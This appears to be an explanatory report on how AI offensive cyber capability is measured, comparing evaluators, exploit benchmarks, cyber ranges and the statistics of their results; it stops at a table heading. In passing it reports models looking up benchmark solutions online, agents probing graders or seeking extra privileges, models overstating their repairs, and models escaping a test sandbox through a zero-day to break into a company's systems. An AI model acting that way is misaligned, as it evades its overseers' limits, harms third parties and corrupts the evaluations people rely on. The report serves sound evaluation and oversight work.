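# Assessing AI Offensive Cyber Capability When Evaluation Projects Share Assumptions

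## What is measured, who measures it, and why agreement matters

Evaluations of offensive cyber capability test whether an AI system can find weaknesses in software or computer networks and use them to break in. Government institutes, non-profits, companies and universities run these evaluations. AI developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and security agencies use them to advise organisations that might be attacked. An *evaluation project* is one organisation's programme of tests, with its own tasks, procedure and published results. The results of separate projects often agree.

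In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pointed to one such agreement in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI estimates the speed of progress from how long a human expert needs for the hacking tasks that the best models can finish. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI noted that results from METR, a research non-profit that makes the same kind of measurement for software engineering in general, implied a doubling every 4.2 months. It called the direction and speed of change consistent across the models, methods and "independent data" it had examined.

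How much the METR figure should add to confidence in AISI's depends on whether the two estimates share sources of error. If they share none, there is no reason to expect a fault that made AISI's figure too low to make METR's too low by the same amount, so a close match is good evidence that neither is far off. If both depend on the same mistaken premise about how to measure progress, they could match whether or not progress was really that fast, and the second figure would add very little. The actual case is probably somewhere in between, because AISI and METR use different tasks but much the same method.

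### Flaws, exploits and attacks

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security, and an *exploit* is a working means of using it. A window latch that does not quite catch is a vulnerability, and a tool that lifts the latch from outside is an exploit. A *known vulnerability* is one that somebody has published, usually together with a fix, and it stays dangerous as long as some users have not installed the fix. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had zero days to repair it. The difference matters for testing because a model may have read about a known vulnerability during training but has to work out a zero-day for itself.

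The claim that a model "can hack" may refer to any of four achievements. The first is finding a flaw in software. The second is proving that someone can trigger the flaw, often with an input that makes the program crash. The third is building a working exploit, which turns the flaw into a dependable way in. The fourth is completing an attack on a network, which means getting from the entry point to the attacker's target and may take several flaws in a row, with a lot of searching in between.

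Professional testers make similar distinctions. In its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, treats finding flaws in code and writing exploits for them as separate skills. In April 2025 Irregular added another skill, recognising that a particular system runs software with a known vulnerability. A model could be good at this, which partly involves looking things up, and still be unable to write an exploit.

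A test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates how far apart these achievements can be. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran it jointly in July 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that the model attempted ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that use recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tasks supply the vulnerability, so they do not test whether a model can find one. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a scale that gives credit for intermediate steps such as reproducing a crash. It never reached the most severe outcome, running any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

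Yet Kimi K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, and the browser software is a much harder target. So success on a network does not imply success at every earlier stage against every kind of software. Two projects can both report that a model "can hack" after measuring different things, but then they agree only on a claim that is vaguer than either result.

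### How a test works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*, which can run a command, read the output and choose what to try next. The *token budget* limits the agent's effort, roughly as a time limit does in an exam. It is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are fragments of text, often short words or parts of longer ones.

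The scaffold and the token budget both affect the score. To estimate the speed of progress, AISI used a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the cap they succeed too often for the calculation to work. On simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reports that its scores on a widely used programming test tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. It thinks differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget are the likely reason.

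Many tests are *capture-the-flag tasks* (CTFs), hacking puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. A program can check the string, so evaluators can run large numbers of attempts without a human judge. But a correct flag does not show how the model got it. CAISI reviewed the records of models working on Cybench, an academic set of 40 such tasks, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken the solution from the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. A model's exposure to a test's solutions, in training or during the test, is called *contamination*.

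The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out that CTFs are also artificial because they specify exactly what to look for, and a real attacker seldom has that help. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that developers have no standard way of equipping their agents, which makes it hard to compare results between companies.

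Testing on a *cyber range* comes closer to a real attack. A range is a simulated computer network where an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Some ranges are much better defended than others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI's newest range has stronger security controls than its early ones and no deliberately planted way in.

### The main projects

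Projects differ in what they test and in which version of a model they can get. The version matters because developers put filters around their public models to block hacking requests, so a public model's failure on a test may only show that the filter works. Government institutes can often avoid this problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI gets access to some models before launch. AISI tested the models on its newest range with their cyber safeguards off. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* describes as building on earlier partnerships. For its July 2026 assessment, CAISI had American models without their outer filters, though any tendency to refuse that came from training remained.

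Small groups have to pay for access to models. In an April 2026 study, Lyptus Research applied METR's method to hacking tasks, with ten security professionals as the human comparison. Its funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, lists model fees among its costs.

Developers can run Irregular's challenges on their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its cyber result on 50 CTF challenges supplied by Irregular. The developer ran them itself, in a scaffold it had not tuned for security work.

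University teams mostly contribute tasks that anyone can use, and some also look for real flaws. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, describes a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that found 15 zero-days in open-source software using the leading models of spring 2025. Google's agent, Big Sleep, had found about 20 by that summer.

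METR belongs in this group, although hacking is not its main subject. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR assigns each of 228 software-engineering tasks the time a professional needs to complete it. METR then estimates how long a task each major model can complete.

| Project | What it tests | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK government) | Self-contained hacking tasks; attacks on cyber ranges | Some models before launch; safeguards off in capability tests |
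| CAISI (US government) | Exploit building on ExploitBench; 285 CTF challenges; earlier, Cybench and CVE-Bench | Agreements with developers; outer filters off; runs downloadable models on its own servers |
| METR (non-profit) | Software-engineering tasks of widely varying length | Covers each major release |
| Lyptus Research (small research group) | Hacking tasks, by METR's method | Pays for use of the models |
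| Irregular (company) | CTF challenges on single skills and on longer scenarios | Can supply challenges for developers to run |
| Academic teams | Public task sets such as ExploitBench and CyberGym; searches for zero-days | The Berkeley team used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Developers | Public and outside task sets; ranges; probing by human experts | Full, including versions without safeguards |

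The table makes the projects look more separate than they are. CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, a testing toolkit documented on AISI's website. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have all cited Cybench, the benchmark on which CAISI caught models looking up solutions. Any project, whichever organization runs it, faces the same risk if its agents have internet access while they work on Cybench.

### Two kinds of independence

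Two projects have *organisational independence* if they have separate staff and separate funding. They have *evidential independence* if, given what the model can really do, learning that one project has misjudged it does not change the probability that the other has too. The definition holds the model's real capability fixed because accurate results should be correlated, since both depend on that capability, and the concern is only with correlated errors.

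Two laboratories in different countries, with different funders, measure the temperature of the same bath. Both use the same make of thermometer, and the factory printed its scale two degrees too high, so both report 39 °C when the water is at 37 °C. Their agreement shows that neither technician misread the scale or wrote down the wrong digit. It cannot reveal the fault in the scale, because the laboratories would also agree if the scale were correct. Adding a hundred more laboratories with the same thermometer would not help. A single laboratory that also tried a second make would have learned more, even without any organisational independence.

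A *shared assumption* is a premise, method, task set or data source that two or more projects rely on, so that one fault in it affects them all. In the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, the sharing is obvious. Two institutes from different governments put their names to it, but there was only one set of tests, so a flaw in ExploitBench would have misled both. The sharing is less visible in *Think Fast* (2026), which studies what models can do without writing out their reasoning. One of its task sets has 127 short security tasks, 36 of which have human timings taken from the Lyptus study. If the Lyptus experts were unusually slow, both studies would overstate the length of the tasks that models can complete, even though different people wrote the two studies.

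Lyptus and METR show that evidence can still be useful when the organisations producing it are not fully independent. The founder of Lyptus says he borrowed METR's methodology for the group's forerunner study (Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*), and the $73,000 that funded the April 2026 work came in two grants through Joel Becker, who works at METR. But Lyptus recruited its own experts and timed them on hacking tasks, so a mistake in METR's timings of software engineers would not affect Lyptus's results, though a mistake in the shared method would.

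Evaluation projects are independent only with respect to particular faults. Separate staff and funding protect against some faults, such as a mistake in the analysis or a developer's commercial interest in a reassuring result, but not against a bad task set that they all use.

This matters in practice because developers are supposed to act on accumulated evidence. Their safety policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum advises firms to use several evaluations to judge these thresholds, since one is unlikely to be conclusive, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. A firm that simply counts agreeing results may count the same evidence several times if the evaluations share assumptions.

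Governments act on such results too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on network defence, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's newest range. The agency had helped review the range's security design, so its advice was not independent evidence about the models.

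A shared error can also hide danger. If several projects used tight token budgets, they could agree that a model fell short of a threshold, even though it might reach that threshold for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

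## Tests that ask a model to find or exploit a vulnerability

Before a model starts work, the evaluator sets a token budget, picks the flaws, decides how much to tell the model about them, supplies the tools and defines what counts as proof. These choices can affect the score as much as the model does. In two 2026 studies of known flaws, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, passed about 80% of the attack tasks in one and under 1% in the other, and both results could be correct.

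### One test, step by step

ExploitGym is a set of 898 exploit-building tasks. University researchers designed it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave them access to models and helped run some of the experiments. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one test from start to finish.

The researchers built ExploitGym from 898 flaws that affected real software, all of which have fixes. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome), and 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Automated crash-hunting tools found many of the flaws, but a bug that crashes a program does not always give an attacker a way in, so some of the tasks may be impossible. Nobody knows how many, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

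The model then gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it does not get the fix, which would show which lines are faulty. A success therefore shows that the model can build an exploit for a flaw that somebody else discovered.

The model works inside a standard coding tool, usually one made by its own developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, without special security software. It can download ordinary software packages, but the researchers block the rest of the internet so that it cannot look up a solution. It has one attempt of at most two hours.

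This time limit lowers strong models' scores more than weak ones'. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that was not publicly available, was still adding successes well after two hours, so a shorter test would have made the two models look more alike.

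To prove a break-in, the model must submit a flag that is new for each run and that only an intruder could read. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210. But a model can capture the flag through a flaw other than the assigned one, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. That left 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. In the rejected cases, the model had often noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. An assessment of how dangerous a particular flaw is should exclude these cases, but an assessment of break-in risk should probably include them, because the model did part of the flaw-finding itself.

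The AI judge can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts every time. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two mistakes, both times giving credit for an unrelated bug, which the experts had found in 28 of the attempts. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the overall result.

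The software's defences had the largest effect. All these results are from runs with standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Mythos Preview's score on the 898 tasks is therefore 25% if any break-in counts, 17% if the exploit must use the assigned flaw, and about 5% if the protections must also be on.

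### Capture-the-flag sets

CTF tasks require less of the model, because someone designed the puzzle to have a solution and the program is usually small. Cybench was for a time the usual public benchmark. The best models solved about 10% of its tasks in early 2024. By 2026 they solved nearly all of them, a state called *saturation*, in which a test no longer measures differences among the best models.

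Irregular's short single-skill challenges are nearly saturated. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, both GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 challenges at least once. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra, a later and stronger OpenAI model, solved only 20 of the 22 at least once. Yet Astra succeeded on every attempt at the vulnerability research challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on those challenges had fallen six points from 91% in the earlier assessment. When scores are this close to the maximum, a shift of that size can hide a real improvement or look like one.

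Evaluators can delay saturation by sorting tasks by difficulty. AISI reports a model's average success rate at each difficulty level of its own CTF suite, so the harder levels stay informative after the easy ones saturate.

A model may also have read a puzzle's solution in training. This contamination is a separate problem from lookups like the ones CAISI caught on Cybench, which leave a trace in the record. With contamination, the record may show only that the model solved the puzzle very quickly.

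Cutting off the internet helps less than it used to. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym in July 2026, without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. The models got out through a zero-day in the software they used to download packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) say the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark. The episode was strong evidence of hacking ability, but any answers the models obtained that way would have made their ExploitGym scores meaningless.

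### Triggering known flaws, and going further

CyberGym, also from Berkeley, moved testing from puzzles to real software. According to Decipher, it contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The model gets a description of the flaw and the source code, and must produce an input that makes the program crash. Software can detect the crash without an AI judge, which makes large-scale testing easier. However, CyberGym does not measure whether a model can take over a program or only crash it.

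Crashing programs has become easy for the best models. Heldt and colleagues ran a similar test on 209 published flaws, passing an attack if it reproduced observable signs of the flaw. GPT-5.5 passed on 201 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 167, the 80% mentioned above. Opus 4.7's other result, under 1%, comes from ExploitGym, where it had to build working exploits and succeeded on 7 of 898. Lack of ability does not fully explain that low score, since Wang and colleagues found that the model often gave up early because it judged the flaw impossible to exploit, and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15.

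CVE-Bench tests models on 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In part of the test, called the "zero-day" setting, the model gets no description of the flaw, but its training data may include one because the flaws are public. The best early agents succeeded on up to 13% of the tasks. Doroshenko, who compiles benchmark scores in a newsletter, listed GPT-5.5 at 93.1% in June 2026.

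*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in exploiting a V8 bug. It divides the work into 16 steps in five stages, and a program checks each step. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 bugs with V8's protections on. The table shows the number of bugs on which each of four models reached each stage in the main experiment.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
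|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains damage | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gets past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row means little, because Lee and Brumley give the model the fix, which points to the faulty code. A pass-or-fail test would lose the information in the middle rows. It would give a score of zero to both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that triggered only five of the flaws and got no further with any of them.

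The grader runs every submission three times with different random values and counts a step only if it works every time. In 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which is useless once the values change, and none earned credit. They also recorded 19 cases in which agents probed the grader or tried to gain extra privileges, and two in which agents tried to write files where they had no permission. None of these attempts worked. Under this rule, an exploit that works two times in three gets no credit, though it might be good enough for an attacker.

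Mythos Preview solved 18 of Lee and Brumley's 41 V8 bugs, or 44%. On ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs, it exploited 38 with protections off and 17 of those, or 9% of the 185, with protections on. Differences in the bugs may explain part of the gap, but the rules differ too. Lee and Brumley show the model the fix, allow 300 rounds of thinking and tool use instead of ExploitGym's two hours, and count a bug as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. On the median bug that Mythos Preview solved, two of the three attempts worked. If that was also the average, a single attempt would succeed on about 12 of the 41 bugs, or 29%.

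The scaffold also affected the results. GPT-5.5 produced no full exploits with the standard scaffold and one with OpenAI's own Codex tool. When Lee and Brumley sent models reminders during the attempt, the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

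How models rank depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics considered GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview across a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12 on the Linux kernel tasks in ExploitGym, but it was far behind on ExploitBench.

### How precise is 18 out of 41?

Suppose the 41 bugs were a random sample from a large population of similar bugs. Mythos Preview's success rate on the whole population could then differ from 44% simply because of which bugs ended up in the sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of population rates that fit the result reasonably well. With an observed rate $\hat p$, a sample of $n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

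$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For ExploitBench, $\hat p = 18/41 = 0.439$ and $z^2/n = 0.094$. The 95% interval is centered at 0.444 and extends 0.145 on each side, so it runs from about 30% to 59%. To check the lower end, suppose the true rate were 30%. The expected number of successes would be about 12, with a standard deviation of about 3. The observed 18 is roughly two standard deviations above that, as it should be at the end of a 95% interval.

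More tasks make the interval narrower. ExploitGym's result of 157 out of 898 gives an interval of about 15% to 20%. A model that scores zero may still have some ability. For example, GPT-5.5's 0 out of 41 in the main experiment is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the 41 bugs were not a random sample. They are all in one program and were all reported since 2024. Several belong to the same family, so a model that can exploit one may well be able to exploit the others. It is impossible to calculate from these numbers how well the set represents browser bugs in general, let alone flaws in other software. Two such intervals also should not be used to compare models that tried the same 41 bugs, because a hard bug is hard for both. Comparing the models' results bug by bug is better.

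### Real systems without planted flaws

In all the tests discussed so far, the evaluators knew that a flaw was there. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges that don't require a known flaw. They use real phones, databases, web services and other systems, mostly with their normal defences in place. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and a fixed starting position, but nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. A hidden flag confirms success.

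Nobody knows the solutions beforehand, so Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how thoroughly others have already searched the software for flaws. It breaks the success rates down by predicted difficulty. Overall, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
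|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's lead is large in each of the first three groups. The results only partly support the predicted difficulty labels, so a statement that a model "can solve Hard challenges" depends on uncertain labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular acknowledges that its predictions have error bars and recommends reading results across the whole suite.

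Some challenges use older versions of software with known flaws, so not every success involves a zero-day. Irregular's total of 86 covers both kinds. Astra found several new flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. It also found one in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around web content, so an attacker would need a further flaw to take over an ordinary browser.

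One of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes is hard to classify as exploiting a known or an unknown flaw, because the flaw was already public but no exploit existed for the model to copy. The task was to run code outside a sandbox. In the project's public records, the model noticed a fix that the maintainers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, and it recognised that the installed version was still vulnerable. It had a working exploit within five hours of the merge, and the fix reached users four days later.

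Real systems change, so a result depends on when the test was run. In Irregular's earlier assessment, which used a smaller version of the suite, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%). In the later assessment, it solved 15%. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. Astra's 38% should be compared with the 15%, because comparing it with the 10% would exaggerate the improvement.

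### Flaws that nobody has published

Heldt and colleagues tried to avoid contamination in another way. They tested models on five pieces of software, mostly with flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves. The researchers had reported some of these flaws privately and the maintainers had not yet fixed them, so no public description existed at the time. A program graded each attack from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

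Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60. Three Chinese models were close behind: GLM-5.3 at 0.59, Qwen3.8 Max at 0.53 and Kimi K3 at 0.52. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.04. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.12 over 17 attacks.

GPT-5.5 scored 201 out of 209 on published flaws, but comparing that result with these scores does not show that models mostly remember what they have read. Heldt and colleagues reject the comparison because the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and scoring. No model took both the published-flaw test and the main unpublished one. Measuring the effect of publication would require testing the same models on published and unpublished flaws of similar difficulty.

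The ranking also warrants caution. Kimi K3 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol here, yet it never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol found zero-days in phones and databases for Irregular. Heldt and colleagues note that performance depends on scaffolds and budgets as well as models, and they chose the software because they knew it well. Five programs are too few to overturn a ranking from larger tests, but they are a reason not to treat such a ranking as settled.

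Heldt and colleagues also tested repairs and found that the models often overstated their success. In 9 of the 12 cases where a model reported completely repairing an unpublished flaw and the score was known, the repair scored below full marks, so a test that relied on the models' own reports would have badly overrated them.

### Refusals

A model that declines a task scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even though the researchers had arranged for OpenAI to switch off the model's outer filters. These refusals hardly affected its score, because at its usual success rate it would have solved about two of the tasks. With the normal filters on, GPT-5.5 went from 120 successes to none, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

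### Low coverage and false alarms

In May 2026, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues concluded in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that general-purpose models are not yet reliable security tools, which seems to contradict the high scores. They tested six such models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two ways.

In the white-box test, models could read the source code and had to label 150 pieces of code as vulnerable or harmless. The reported false positive rate, the share of harmless code that a model labels vulnerable, was 10–50%. Individual results ranged from 15% for OpenAI's Codex 5.3 to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable code but also flagged 43% of the harmless code.

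About half of the test samples were vulnerable, but the share is much smaller in real software, so false alarms are a bigger problem there. If 10 functions in 1,000 were vulnerable, a reviewer would get about 9 correct warnings and 427 false ones at Sonnet 4.6's rates. The paper's own specialised model had the lowest false positive rate in the study, 9.7%, and would still produce about 96 false warnings for 8 or 9 correct ones.

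In the black-box test, the models had to find 118 known flaws in five web applications without seeing the source code. Dahiya and colleagues' headline figures are that general models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with a browser tool and a security-testing tool. Their detailed counts are higher, at 17 of 118 (14%) without the tools and 36 of 118 (31%) with them. The upper headline figures of 8% and 19% match the counts for the first two applications alone, which are 4 of 53 and 10 of 53. Coverage was low by either measure, but the headline figures probably understate it.

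Dahiya and colleagues argue that security needs models and agents built for the purpose. When they gave Claude Code a set procedure for each type of flaw, it found 83 of the 118. This large improvement came from putting a general-purpose model in a better scaffold, so it supports specialised agents more than specialised models. The researchers also develop specialised models, and created both the web applications and the procedures. A test on applications written by somebody else would be more convincing.

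These results are compatible with high exploit scores for several reasons. Coverage is the share of an application's flaws that a model finds, whereas an exploit test usually supplies the flaw and measures what the model can do with it, so a model can be good at exploiting flaws and still overlook most of them. The models tested for coverage were also weaker than those with the highest exploit scores. Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 157. Dahiya and colleagues could not test Mythos because their requests were refused as a cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs.

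Attackers and defenders need different things from a model. One of the five applications is an online marketplace with 32 flaws, 12 of them critical. A model that finds a single critical flaw has a coverage of only 3%. That is of little use to a defender who has to fix them all, but it may be enough for an attacker to get in. False alarms also matter less to an attacker who can try each suspected flaw on a private copy of the software and discard the ones that fail. An exploit test with a hidden flag is similar, since a wrong guess takes the model some time but does not lower its score.

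## Tests on simulated networks

An exploit test usually covers one flaw in one program. An intruder in a company network has to get through several machines, decide at each one where to go next, and use what the earlier ones revealed. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this in one long attempt. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes how AISI first adapted public CTFs, then built its own ranges because the CTFs were too simple, unrealistic, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

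### Why long attacks are harder

A long attack gives a model many chances to fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the model has a 95% chance of success at each. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

Such a model rarely fails at any given step but fails at the whole attack four times out of five.

Recovering from mistakes can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing. If the model notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and the chance of finishing rises to about 92%. Raising the model's skill from 95% to 98% per step, without retries, would only bring it to 52%. Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, and a model may find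 a way around a step. Still, the calculation shows how a modest improvement can take a model from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

Evaluators report both the average number of steps a model completes and how often it completes the whole attack. The average lets them compare models that never finish. Steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 24 of 32 has not necessarily done three quarters of the work.

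### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full completions, from spring 2026. An early version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

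*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range and could not complete the attack, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Cooling Tower remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones despite having less than a quarter as many steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty when the ranges differ.

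In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI did not report it completing Cooling Tower.

With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between six completions and three. If the two models were equally good and their nine completions fell at random among their 20 combined attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The same calculation applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it had improved.

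AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its self-contained hacking tasks, because it has many tasks and only a few ranges.

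### How the token budget changes the score

AISI plots the steps a model completes on a range against the tokens it uses. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its score depends partly on where AISI stopped the test. AISI also found that recent models gain the most from more tokens, so a tight token limit would narrow the newest models' lead, as ExploitGym's time limit does.

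AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to measure recent models. Even among self-contained tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.

The cost of the same token budget varies widely between models. At advertised prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. However, the DeepSeek model did not get as far on The Last Ones, and extra attempts would help only if it did not get stuck in the same place each time.

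### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the company has separate account systems for general business, administrators and researchers. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection software on the machines.

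Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, at second hand, that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. So until a model succeeded, failure could have meant the task was impossible.

The models received a goal but no hints. They had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by submitting a scrambled form of the administrator's password, which served the same purpose as the flag in a CTF.

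| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Some news reports, including The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as about five hours, which was the time of its fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

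Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI considers this a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The range may explain part of the change, since a network with a planted route gives a model less reason to do original research.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This may be true, but the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, and AISI still plans to test models from other companies. Mythos Preview was tested earlier and on easier ranges, so its results don't establish how it would have done on Zero Energy.

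### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI disclosed many differences between its test and a real attack. The table gives the likely direction of each difference's effect, based on judgement rather than measurement.

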